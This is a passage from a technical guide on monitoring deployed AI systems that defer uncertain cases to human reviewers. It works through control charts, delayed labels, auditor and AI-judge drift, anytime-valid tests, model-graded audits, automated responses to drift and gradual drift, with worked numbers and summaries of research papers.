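| 1% | 8 | 34 | 550 |
| 5% | 40 | 11 | 180 |
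| 10% | 80 | 6.7 | 110 |
| 20% | 160 | 3.9 | 60 |

Each row allows one false alarm a year, by Wald's approximation. If an audit costs 5, like any other review, 40 audits a day cost 73,000 a year. Sixteen extra errors a day cost 800, so a year of audits costs as much as three months of an undetected doubling in errors. The same chart takes much longer to detect smaller rises, about a month for a rise from 2% to 3%.

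### When the answers come late

These delays apply only if the auditor knows the right answer on the same day. Ginart and colleagues also assume this, and leave late labels to future work. If every answer arrives $L$ days late, the average wait for an alarm becomes $L + 11$ days. A one-week backlog of audits raises the wait to 18 days and the number of extra errors to about 290. In breast screening, doctors may discover a missed cancer only years later, when the hospital may have replaced the software that missed it.

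Some errors also surface sooner than others. Suppose auditors ask suppliers to confirm the payments they check, and half of the errors surface within 10 days and the rest within 60. If the operator counts every payment without a complaint as correct, recent weeks will always look better than they were.

Waiting 60 days for every case solves this, but the alarm comes about 71 days after the change. It is faster to chart the errors known exactly 10 days after each decision and compare them with a baseline counted the same way. A doubling of the error rate then appears as a rise from 1% to 2%. The chart needs 19 days of audits to detect this rise because fewer errors are visible by day 10, but the alarm still comes only 29 days after the change. The comparison is fair as long as errors keep surfacing at the same speed. If suppliers start to complain sooner, the chart will show a rise even though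 the system makes no more errors.

### Proving that a cutoff is safe, and repairing it

A chart without an alarm doesn't prove that the risk is low. To show that, an operator needs a test like the one behind the 179 labels mentioned earlier, which Priye and colleagues base on the exact binomial distribution. The test shows that selective risk is at most 10% if a system with a true risk of 10% would make that few errors no more than 5% of the time. With no errors, 29 cases are enough, because $0.9^{29} = 0.047$. A system with a true risk of 5% will make some errors, so it needs a larger sample. With 179 cases, the test allows up to 11 errors.

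The requirement rises to 450 per group when there are fifty groups, because the chance of wrongly passing any of them must stay at 5%. It rises to 13,407 when the true risk is 9%, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%. In the running example, it takes about 500 audits to show that a true risk of 2% is below 4%, or nearly two weeks at 40 audits a day.

Sometimes a system can meet its required precision (the share of automatic decisions that are right) only by deferring most of its cases to humans. Priye and colleagues tested an AI agent that chose the right function call 83% of the time. With a required precision of 80%, the agent could act alone on 79% of calls. At 90%, it could act alone on only 17%.

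A test result applies only to cases like those in the sample. To see what happens after a shift, Priye and colleagues used a public collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some of these requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the assistant's categories. The researchers created a prior shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests. When it reached 30%, precision under the old cutoffs fell to 0.753, below the paper's usual target of 0.90. They created a conditional shift by turning some of the model's confident right answers into errors without changing the requests.

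| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight old labels, true mix known | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Prior: 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight old labels, mix estimated | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Conditional, 5% severity | Choose new cutoffs with fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Conditional, 10% severity | Choose new cutoffs with fresh labels | No cutoff passed | 0 |

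Reweighting makes the old labelled cases resemble the new traffic by giving out-of-scope requests more weight. It needs no new labels, but it met the target only when the researchers supplied the true mix of requests. With an estimated mix, the system answered more requests and got too many of them wrong. Reweighting can't repair a conditional shift, because the requests look the same as before. Fresh labels help, but at 5% severity they restored precision only by roughly halving coverage.

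Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% in only 11.3% of runs within 2,000 probes. If the probes were incoming requests, the monitor had only about 100 labels, and the shift would have added two or three errors among them. The CUSUM in the running example needs about 450 audits to detect a rise of two percentage points, so it wouldn't be reliable with 100 labels either. The errors from the shift also had high scores, so reviews of deferred cases would have missed them.

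### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Audits work when someone can still find out the right answer, but sometimes the decision itself makes this impossible. For example, a hospital may use TREWS, which estimates a patient's chance of developing septic shock under standard care. If the estimate is high, doctors may give antibiotics and prevent the shock. The prediction then looks wrong, although it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment.

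*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies how to monitor systems whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict, an effect called performativity. Counting errors only among untreated patients can mislead, because the mix of untreated patients depends on how much doctors trust the system. In one simulation, doctors began to rely on the system more heavily halfway through, while its predictions stayed as accurate as before. A CUSUM of the overall error rate among untreated patients produced far too many false alarms.

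Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% used to develop the condition and 40% do now, calibration has changed, however many patients the doctors treat. The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The analyst can also take other recorded factors into account, such as age.
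- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that isn't in the records, but its effect on the comparison must stay the same over time.

Suppose doctors can tell which patients look especially ill and treat them. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% would develop the condition without treatment, but only 20% of those left untreated do. If the true risk rises to 40% and the gap between it and the rate among untreated patients stays at 10 points, that rate rises to 30%, and the chart can detect the change. If doctors notice the problem and select patients more carefully, the gap may grow to 20 points. The rate among untreated patients then stays at 20%, so the chart can't detect the change. In a simulation where doctors changed their selection at the same time as the risk changed, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

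The chart itself is a variant of the CUSUM. In its logistic-regression version, the statistic is

$$C(t) = \max_{t' \le t}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=t'}^{t} (Y_i - p_i)\,Z_i\Big\|,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if untreated patient $i$ developed the condition and 0 if not, $p_i$ is the probability expected from earlier patients, and $Z_i$ contains the predicted risk and any other factors. The maximum covers every possible starting point $t'$ for the change. To set the alarm limit, Feng and colleagues repeatedly simulate outcomes without a change for the patients seen so far, so the limit adapts when the mix of untreated patients changes.

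Over-trust slows this chart down. In the main simulation, the fault was largest among patients with the highest predicted risk. When doctors trusted the system strongly, they treated nearly all of these patients, leaving few untreated ones in whom the fault could be detected, so detection took longer. A competing method, which gave more weight to the rare untreated patients, never detected the fault at high trust, even though it was given the true treatment probabilities. But when the fault affected patients at both ends of the risk scale, trust made little difference, because doctors still left the low-risk patients untreated.

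Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using records from a San Francisco hospital. The chart used 200 patients as a baseline, started in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and their health. The chart couldn't show which of these changes caused the alarm, and the researchers assumed conditional exchangeability without testing it.

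A fraud system has the same problem when it blocks a purchase, because cardholders don't dispute payments that didn't go through. The 9 honest purchases that the example system wrongly blocks each day therefore don't appear in the fraud records. Auditors may be able to identify some of them by calling the customers. Otherwise the company would have to let a small random share of suspicious purchases through and accept the losses.

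### Auditors can drift too

An audit measures the system's errors through a person's judgment, and that judgment can change. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of real errors and wrongly object to 1% of correct answers. The error rate they report is then

$$0.80 \times \text{risk} + 0.01 \times (1 - \text{risk}),$$

or 2.6% when the true risk is 2%. When the risk doubles, the reported rate rises only to 4.2%, and a CUSUM tuned to this rise takes 18 days to detect it instead of 11.

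It is worse if the auditors' own error rates change. If they become stricter and object to 3% of correct answers, the reported rate rises to 4.5% even though the system's performance hasn't changed. If they get tired and catch only 40% of real errors in the same month that the risk doubles, the reported rate stays at 2.6%, and the chart doesn't show the increase.

Hospitals have also started to use AI models as judges to audit text that other AI systems write, such as notes from patient visits. These judges' verdicts can depend heavily on how they are instructed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

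Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians check a random sample of cases and that hospitals run a CUSUM on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. They haven't tested the idea yet. A rise in disagreement may mean that the judge has changed, but it can also result from a change in the note-writing system, the mix of patients or the clinicians' own standards. For example, if notes start to omit follow-up instructions and the judge doesn't look for them, its scores stay steady while clinicians object more often.

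The proposal therefore depends on careful audits. The sample has to include notes that the judge passed, because a judge can't refer an error it doesn't detect. It should also include cases where the clinician and the judge agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Clinicians shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A similar influence could explain the rising agreement at one of the British chest X-ray sites.

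Even careful experts disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's objections mattered. The measured error rate may therefore jump just because a different urologist takes over the audits. Rotating auditors at random spreads their differences evenly over time. Having two auditors independently check some of the same cases shows when one of them starts judging differently, but not when both change in the same way.

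A fixed set of cases with known answers can be used to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly re-score a set that people labelled before monitoring began. Changes in the system can't affect these old cases, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to re-score the set often enough for a change in its scoring to show up before, or soon after, the main monitor raises an alarm about the system.

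The same idea could work for human auditors. If the example team mixes four old cases into each day's audits, two of them with known errors, a CUSUM of missed errors would detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% in about a week. Auditors may recognise cases they have seen before, so the set of old cases has to be large. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed cases can't show how well a judge handles new kinds of cases, so they want clinicians to keep reviewing fresh ones. The known answers can also go out of date. If a new clinical guideline changes the right diagnosis, an auditor who follows it will seem to make more mistakes until someone corrects the old labels.

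## Tests for continual checking, and what an alarm should trigger

A control chart limits how often false alarms occur but can't rule them out. If the example team's audit chart averages one false alarm a year, there is about a 63% chance of at least one in the first year, and over a long enough period one is certain. That is acceptable if an alarm only starts an investigation. A false alarm is far more disruptive if it automatically rolls back the software or sends every case to people. For alarms like these, the team may want a guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

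### Why an ordinary test can't be repeated every day

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the team tests each day's audits separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ days is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 51% after two weeks and 79% after a month. In a year, the team should expect about 18 false alarms.

Pooling all the audits so far before each test slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. For a two-sided 5% test on growing data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and 32% after fifty, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with a standard confidence bound set to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, but when they recomputed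 it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test weaker than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, describes a similar case in which a simulated chatbot gave false information in 28% of conversations for 50 weeks, below the 30% alarm threshold. Ordinary weekly confidence intervals raised four false alarms. A monitor designed for repeated checks raised none, although its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm.

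### Tests built from bets

An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee however often someone looks at the results. Such a test can be built as a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each audit, bets that the decision is wrong. The odds are fair if selective risk is 2%, so the stake grows on average only if the risk is higher.

To detect a rise to 4%, a good bet multiplies the stake by $0.04/0.02 = 2$ when the decision is wrong and by $0.96/0.98 \approx 0.98$ when it is right. The logarithms of these numbers are the weights in the audit CUSUM. If the first 40 audits find two errors, the stake becomes

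$$1 \times 2^2 \times \left(\frac{0.96}{0.98}\right)^{38} \approx 1.83.$$

If the next 40 find none, it falls to about 0.80.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator raises an alarm at 20, so the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. The operator can check after every audit, or stop and resume, without weakening this guarantee.

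The same idea gives a confidence bound that holds at every moment. The operator runs a separate series of bets against each possible value of the risk and discards a value once the stake against it reaches 20. The smallest remaining value is a lower bound on the risk. If the risk is constant, there is a 95% chance that the bound never rises above it.

### The cost in delay

If selective risk doubles on the first day of monitoring, the stake reaches 20 after about nine days. But the stake shrinks whenever the system works well, and unlike a CUSUM, it has no floor. After 100 quiet days it is about $10^{-11}$. If the risk doubles then, the test takes another 89 days to raise an alarm, compared with 11 days for the CUSUM that allows one false alarm a year.

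Podkopaev and Ramdas get round this by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With the bets above, this method is the same as the CUSUM with the cautious alarm limit from the previous section, which takes 27 days. The stricter guarantee no longer holds, because false alarms are again rare only on average.

A compromise is to start a new test each month and give each one a smaller share of the 5% than the last. If the $k$th test gets $6 \times 0.05/(\pi^2 k^2)$, the shares add up to 5% over an unlimited number of months. A doubling after 100 days then takes about 28 days to detect. This keeps the strict guarantee, but detection takes roughly two and a half weeks longer than with the ordinary CUSUM, which leads to about 270 more errors in the example.

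The quantity a test tracks can also delay the alarm. When the risk may vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the average risk since monitoring began. If a system's risk jumps from 2% to 4% after 100 days, that average takes another 100 days to reach 3%. In glide's second simulation, the rate of false information starts to climb after week 15 and passes the 30% threshold in week 18, but the monitor doesn't raise its alarm until week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%. An operator who wants prompt alarms should restart the average regularly or calculate it over a recent window.

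### Alarms only for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to ignore changes that do little harm. The operator first uses labelled cases from normal operation to calculate an upper bound on the usual risk, then adds a tolerance. The method raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds that total. MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for an open-source version of the method, has an upper bound of 8% and a tolerance of five points, so the lower bound must exceed 13%. The monitor raised alarms on two simulated streams, one with an abrupt shift and one with a slow shift, but not on a stable one.

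The blurred scans in the running example would not trigger such an alarm, because they leave selective risk unchanged. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. A monitor based on how damaged the images look would therefore have raised alarms for the wrong ones.

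However, the tolerance can hide a real problem. In the example, a month of audits gives a selective risk of 2% with an upper bound of about 2.8%. If the operator tolerates one more percentage point, the lower bound must exceed 3.8% to trigger an alarm. If the true risk doubles to 4%, even the best possible bet needs about 56,000 audits to show that the risk is above 3.8%, which takes nearly four years at 40 audits a day. Detecting a rise to 8% takes four days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay falls as the rise in risk grows.

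An operator who wants to detect a doubling needs a more precise baseline or a smaller tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as 3%, which removes the uncertainty about the baseline.

### Adding cheap model grades to human audits

Forty audits a day are few, but another AI model could grade all 800 automatic decisions cheaply. Prediction-powered monitoring uses the human audits to correct the model's grades. In the version by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the estimated risk is

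$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar g_{\text{unaudited}} + \left(\bar e_{\text{audited}} - \eta\,\bar g_{\text{audited}}\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the share of cases the grader marks as wrong, $\bar e$ is the share the auditors find wrong, and $\eta$ is the weight on the grades. Suppose the grader objects to 6% of the 760 unaudited cases and 7.5% of the 40 audited ones, while the auditors find 2.5% wrong. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is $6 + 2.5 - 7.5 = 1\%$.

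A biased grader doesn't bias the estimate, because the same bias appears in both groups and cancels. But its mistakes add noise. If $n$ is the number of audited cases and $N$ the number of unaudited ones, the weight that minimises this noise is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(e, g)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(g)}.$$

When only 2% of decisions are wrong, a grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions is mistaken in most of its objections. If its verdicts get full weight ($\eta = 1$), the 40 audits give an estimate only as precise as 14 audits without a grader. With the best weight, $\eta = 0.23$, the estimate is as precise as about 48 audits without one. The operator has to choose the weight from earlier data, since fitting it to the current batch could bias the estimate.

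The gains in experiments are similarly modest. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model and began adding questions it couldn't answer at step 200. Its risk passed the limit at step 280. With only human labels, one per step, the alarm came at about step 530, and adding model grades moved it to about step 500. With the weight fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528 using the weakest of five graders, almost no earlier than with human labels alone, and at step 461 using the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adjusting the weight as data came in moved these alarms to steps 509 and 450.

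In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only human labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no human labels raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wants 5% should expect longer delays.

### Drift2Act: letting a risk bound choose the response

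Most monitoring research covers only how to raise an alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Drift2Act that also chooses how to respond. It uses unlabelled signals, such as changes in the model's uncertainty, to estimate the type of drift. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate.

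If the bound is at or below a target (20% in the experiments), Drift2Act chooses among actions that use few resources: doing nothing, recalibrating, requesting more labels or adjusting the model using unlabelled data. If the bound is above the target, it immediately hands selected cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a rollback to an earlier version. If a recent rollback rules out another, it schedules retraining instead.

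Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on the Camelyon17 tissue images, pictures of objects in different styles (DomainNet) and artificially altered CIFAR photographs. Labels arrived 50 steps late. The results for the tissue images were:

| Method | Steps above the risk target | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain below a fixed confidence cutoff | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
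| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adjust the model at every step | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The alarm-only method detected the drift after 22 steps and Drift2Act after 20, so nearly all of the difference in recovery came from the response. The fixed cutoff, the closest of these methods to ordinary deferral, left the system above its target for 14 steps on the altered photographs and 27 on DomainNet. Drift2Act left it above target for no steps on the photographs and one on DomainNet.

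There is a problem with the risk bound, though. For $n$ labels at step $t$, Lamaakal and colleagues give it as

$$U_t = \hat R_t + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}, \qquad \delta = 0.05.$$

The largest sample in Lamaakal and colleagues' settings is 64 labels. Even if none of the 64 is an error, the bound is 0.31 at the first step and higher at later steps. It therefore can't fall below the 0.20 target, and the system should hand over cases permanently. Meeting the target at the first step would take about 180 labels with no errors. Yet they report that Drift2Act intervened needlessly in only 10% of safe steps on the tissue images. The experiments probably used a tighter bound or pooled labels between steps. The results may still hold, but the published guarantee doesn't explain them.

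The costs also favour handing cases to people. Abstention costs 0.3 units however many cases are handed over, compared with 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for retraining. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when reviewers run out of time.

### SHIFT-JEV: certified cutoffs on changing data

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a certified cutoff when the data change. They used two open language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, as Jev-style decision models. They set cutoffs on a score that predicts whether an answer is wrong, and certified each one at 90% confidence with the exact binomial test from the previous section. That certification covers only cases like the labelled ones.

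To see how far the cutoffs carried over, Saeed and colleagues applied them to nine altered or unfamiliar test sets with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model. The target for selective risk was 10%:

| Certified score | Tests over target, smaller model | Tests over target, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score (probability, margin, number of options) | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

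With the learned score, the models answered 38% and 56% of cases. The full SHIFT-JEV system never exceeded a target of 5%, but this means little because it answered only 0% and 1.4% of cases. It abstained so often because the labelled set was too small to certify a risk that low. Any report of a safe cutoff should therefore include its coverage.

Saeed and colleagues also tested whether monitors could detect changes as they happened. When some correct answers became more common than others, charts of confidence or input features detected at most 1% of the changes. A label-free test of how often the model gave each answer detected 95% with the smaller model and 99% with the larger. It gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. An operator can add this test to a deferral monitor with little extra work, since the answers are already in the log.

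After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter cutoff. On general-knowledge examination questions, this reduced the share of simulated streams with a risk above the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests, half of which fitted none of the offered categories, the switch lowered the smaller model's coverage from 14% to 5% and raised the share of its streams above the target from 20% to 38%. Raising a cutoff helps only if errors tend to have lower scores than correct answers.

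### Choosing a response

Two faults in the running example show that the right response depends on the cause. In the first, the chance of error doubles at every score. In the second, the system misreads a supplier's new invoices and makes 16 extra errors a day, all with scores of 0.98. Both faults produce 32 errors a day among the automatic decisions, so the team can't tell them apart from an audit chart and has to look at which cases were wrong.

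Suppose 90 cases a day score between 0.90 and 0.95, and these normally include 7 of the 16 errors. The responses then have roughly these effects:

| Response | Automatic errors, first fault | Automatic errors, second fault | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, change nothing yet | 32 | 32 | 200 |
| Raise the cutoff to 0.95 | 18 | 25 | 290 |
| Recalibrate, keep the cutoff at 0.90 | 18 | 32 | 290 (first), 200 (second) |
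| Roll back the model | 16 if an update caused it, otherwise 32 | 32 | 200 |
| Send everything to people | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

For the first fault, recalibration and a higher cutoff have the same effect. A score of 0.95 now means a 10% chance of error, the level at which Chow's rule places the cutoff. The 90 extra reviews cost 450 a day and prevent errors that would cost 700.

Recalibration fails on the second fault because it averages the misread invoices with everything else at that score. If 250 cases score about 0.98 and 19 of them are now wrong, the recalibrated score is about 0.92, still above the cutoff. A better response is to send all of that supplier's invoices to people until someone fixes the problem.

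Rollback is the fastest complete repair when a new version of the model caused the fault, provided the operator also restores the old cutoff. It would not have helped in Grampian, where the AI hadn't changed. Saeed and colleagues make rollback a condition of every update. SHIFT-JEV keeps a retrained model only if it does significantly better on 80 new cases and loses no more than five points of accuracy on older kinds of case. This test rejected every update in a control stage where there was nothing new to learn. With the larger model, it also rejected updates that had improved accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 cases were too few to confirm the gain.

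Sending every case to people would overload the example team, which can properly review only 200 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day. If it rushes through all 1,000 and gets one in ten wrong, it makes 100 errors a day, about three times as many as the faulty system. If it keeps its normal pace, the backlog grows by 800 cases a day and reaches 2,400 after three days. Switching the system back on doesn't clear the backlog, because the usual 200 deferrals a day take up all of the team's time.

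The team therefore needs to plan a limited version of this response in advance. It could review the cases where an error would do the most harm, hold those that can safely wait, and let the system continue with the rest. Spare reviewers, or staff from another department who know the work, would allow a wider handover. Without them, even raising the cutoff to 0.95 would give the team 90 more cases a day than it can review.

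It also makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A CUSUM alarm can trigger an inspection of the cutoff, the software versions and the recent errors, and more audits for a few days. The operator can reserve automatic rollback or a large handover for an alarm from an anytime-valid test, which is unlikely ever to raise a false one. But when a single error could do serious harm, waiting for that alarm may do more harm than an unnecessary rollback.

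### Cutoffs that adjust themselves

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an operator can let audit results move the cutoff continuously. A simple rule for holding selective risk at 2% is

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} + 0.005\,(e - 0.02),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the audited decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. Each error raises the cutoff by 0.0049, and each correct decision lowers it by 0.0001. At a selective risk of 2%, these movements cancel on average.

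If errors double at every score, the cutoff rises by about 0.004 a day at first. With a cutoff of 0.95, the system would decide 710 cases with 18 errors, a risk of 2.5%. At 0.97, it might decide 500 with 8 errors, or 1.6%. The cutoff therefore settles between the two, and selective risk returns to 2%. A chart of selective risk then looks normal again, even though the model is still twice as likely to be wrong at every score and reviewers now receive around 400 cases a day. A cutoff that reacts faster also leaves less time for evidence of the fault to build up on an error chart.

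The rule also depends on the auditors catching errors. If they tire and catch only half, the measured risk drops from 2% to 1% and the cutoff starts to fall. It stops falling when the measured risk is back at 2%, but by then the true risk is 4%.

The operator should therefore chart the cutoff itself as well as the deferral rate. Ordinary CUSUM limits would give too many false alarms, because each cutoff value depends on the previous one. Simulating the rule on data from a stable period gives better limits. Capping the cutoff, at 0.95 for example, can also keep it from overloading the reviewers before anyone has looked for the cause.

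The operator can also use the log more directly, to estimate what selective risk would be at the original cutoff of 0.90. Once the cutoff has risen, reviewers see every case between 0.90 and the new value, and random audits still cover the cases above it. The estimate combines these cases, giving each audited case the right weight. In the example, the estimate stays at 4%, while the reported selective risk at the adjusted cutoff is 2%.

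## Gradual drift

Gradual drift is a series of changes in the same direction, each too small to stand out from ordinary variation. A cutoff that adjusts itself can end up far from where it started this way, and so can scores and error rates. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who slowly move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots.

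Suppose the deferral rate in the running example starts at 20% and falls by 0.0126 percentage points a day, a hundredth of its daily standard deviation σ. After 100 days it is 18.7%. A single small step, such as a lasting fall from 20% to 19.7%, is a different problem because the deviation doesn't grow.

A seasonal change eventually reverses, but until then it can look just like drift. If the deferral rate swings half a σ on either side of 20% over the year, it falls by up to 0.0086σ a day in its steepest weeks, nearly as fast as the drift in the example. From the second year on, the operator can compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

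### Small steps and steady slopes

A fall to 19.7% is a quarter of σ. A one-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ subtracts 0.5 a day and gains back only 0.25, so $\Delta = -0.25$. The sum still tends to fall, and only luck takes it to the alarm limit. With $h = 5$, Siegmund's approximation gives

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2 \times 0.25 \times 6.166} - 2 \times 0.25 \times 6.166 - 1}{2 \times 0.25^2} = \frac{21.8 - 3.1 - 1}{0.125} \approx 140 \text{ days}.$$

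This assumes independent, normally distributed daily rates, an exactly known baseline and a sum that starts at zero. The same chart raises a false alarm about once every 938 days.

On a slope, the sum also tends to fall at first. In the example, the rate is half a σ below normal after 50 days, and from then on the sum climbs faster and faster. Knoth, in *xDcusum.arl*, the manual page for a function in the statistics language R, lists average waits that Zou and colleagues published in 2009. Their three one-sided CUSUMs each have about 1,730 observations between false alarms:

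| Slope (σ per day) | Days to alarm, $k = 0.25$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.75$ | Deferral rate at the alarm, $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 19.7% |
| 0.01 | 57 | 62 | 69 | 19.2% |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 18.1% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 15.2% |

A small allowance detects slow slopes sooner than a large one does, but steep slopes later. Halving the slope from 0.01 to 0.005 lengthens the wait with $k = 0.5$ from 62 to 99 days, a factor of 1.6. Halving a small step can lengthen even the best possible wait fourfold. The wait grows less for a slope because the deviation keeps growing. With a slope of $\beta$, day $t$ adds about $(\beta t)^2/2$ units of evidence, for a total of about $\beta^2 T^3/6$ after $T$ days. The time needed to collect a fixed amount of evidence is therefore proportional to $\beta^{-2/3}$, so halving the slope multiplies that time by $2^{2/3}$,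 or about 1.6.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a moving average trails a steadily changing rate by nine days, a small delay compared with the months that slow drift takes. The three moving-average charts in R Documentation's *xDewma.arl* needed between 52 and 82 observations to detect a slope of 0.01σ, with 500 observations between false alarms. Shewhart's chart, which uses only the latest observation, needed 96 in a table on RDocumentation. Adding rules based on patterns over several points cut this to between 73 and 84. The charts don't all have the same false-alarm rate, so small differences between these figures mean little.

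Gradual drift is harder to detect by comparing two adjacent windows. If each window covers $W$ days, a slope of $\beta$ (in σ per day) produces a difference of $\beta W$ between their averages, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2/W}$. At 0.01σ a day, two one-week windows differ by 0.07σ, far less than the standard error of 0.53σ, and the difference doesn't grow as the drift continues. Two 60-day windows differ by 0.60σ with a standard error of 0.18σ, which is enough to detect, but filling them takes four months. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off on aerial and satellite images, where larger windows caught more shifts but added delay.

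### Errors before the alarm

A small rise in selective risk can do more total harm than a large one because it takes so much longer to detect. The audit chart from the section on monitoring errors looks for a rise from 2% to 4%. If the risk rises only to 2.5%, the average change in the sum per audit is

$$0.025 \times 0.693 - 0.975 \times 0.0206 \approx -0.0028,$$

so this sum also tends to fall. In that case Wald's approximation needs a constant $\theta$, the positive solution of

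$$0.025\,e^{0.693\,\theta} + 0.975\,e^{-0.0206\,\theta} = 1,$$

which is 0.407. With the alarm limit $h = 4.59$,

$$\text{audits to detection} \approx \frac{e^{\theta h} - \theta h - 1}{0.0028\,\theta} = \frac{6.48 - 1.87 - 1}{0.00114} \approx 3{,}200.$$

At 40 audits a day, that is about 80 days. The system makes 4 extra errors a day, so it makes about 320 before the alarm, compared with about 180 for the rise to 4%.

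| Selective risk rises from 2% to | Extra errors a day | Days to alarm | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 2 | 157 | 310 |
| 2.5% | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 3% | 8 | 31 | 250 |
| 4% | 16 | 11 | 180 |
| 8% | 48 | 3 | 140 |

Wald's approximation ignores overshoot, so the true time to detect a rise to 2.5% is closer to 90 days. The calculation also assumes that auditors make no mistakes, that errors are independent and that the usual risk is exactly 2%.

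Tuning the chart to 2.5% instead doesn't help much, because forty audits a day provide little evidence about a change of half a percentage point. With one false alarm a year, the chart still takes about 65 days to detect that rise, and the system makes 260 extra errors in that time.

Gradual drift is even harder to detect when labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a 2026 study, simulated a model that degraded in 20 steps. A detector that received labels a month late raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

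### Baselines that follow the drift

Operators often re-estimate the baseline from recent data so that a chart keeps up with ordinary change, but this also hides gradual drift. Suppose the example operator compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days. If the deferral rate falls by 0.01σ a day, that average stays only 0.155σ above the current rate. If we treat the 30-day average as exact, Siegmund's approximation implies that the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would take about 270 days to signal. By then the deferral rate would have fallen to about 16.5%. With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM would signal in about two months.

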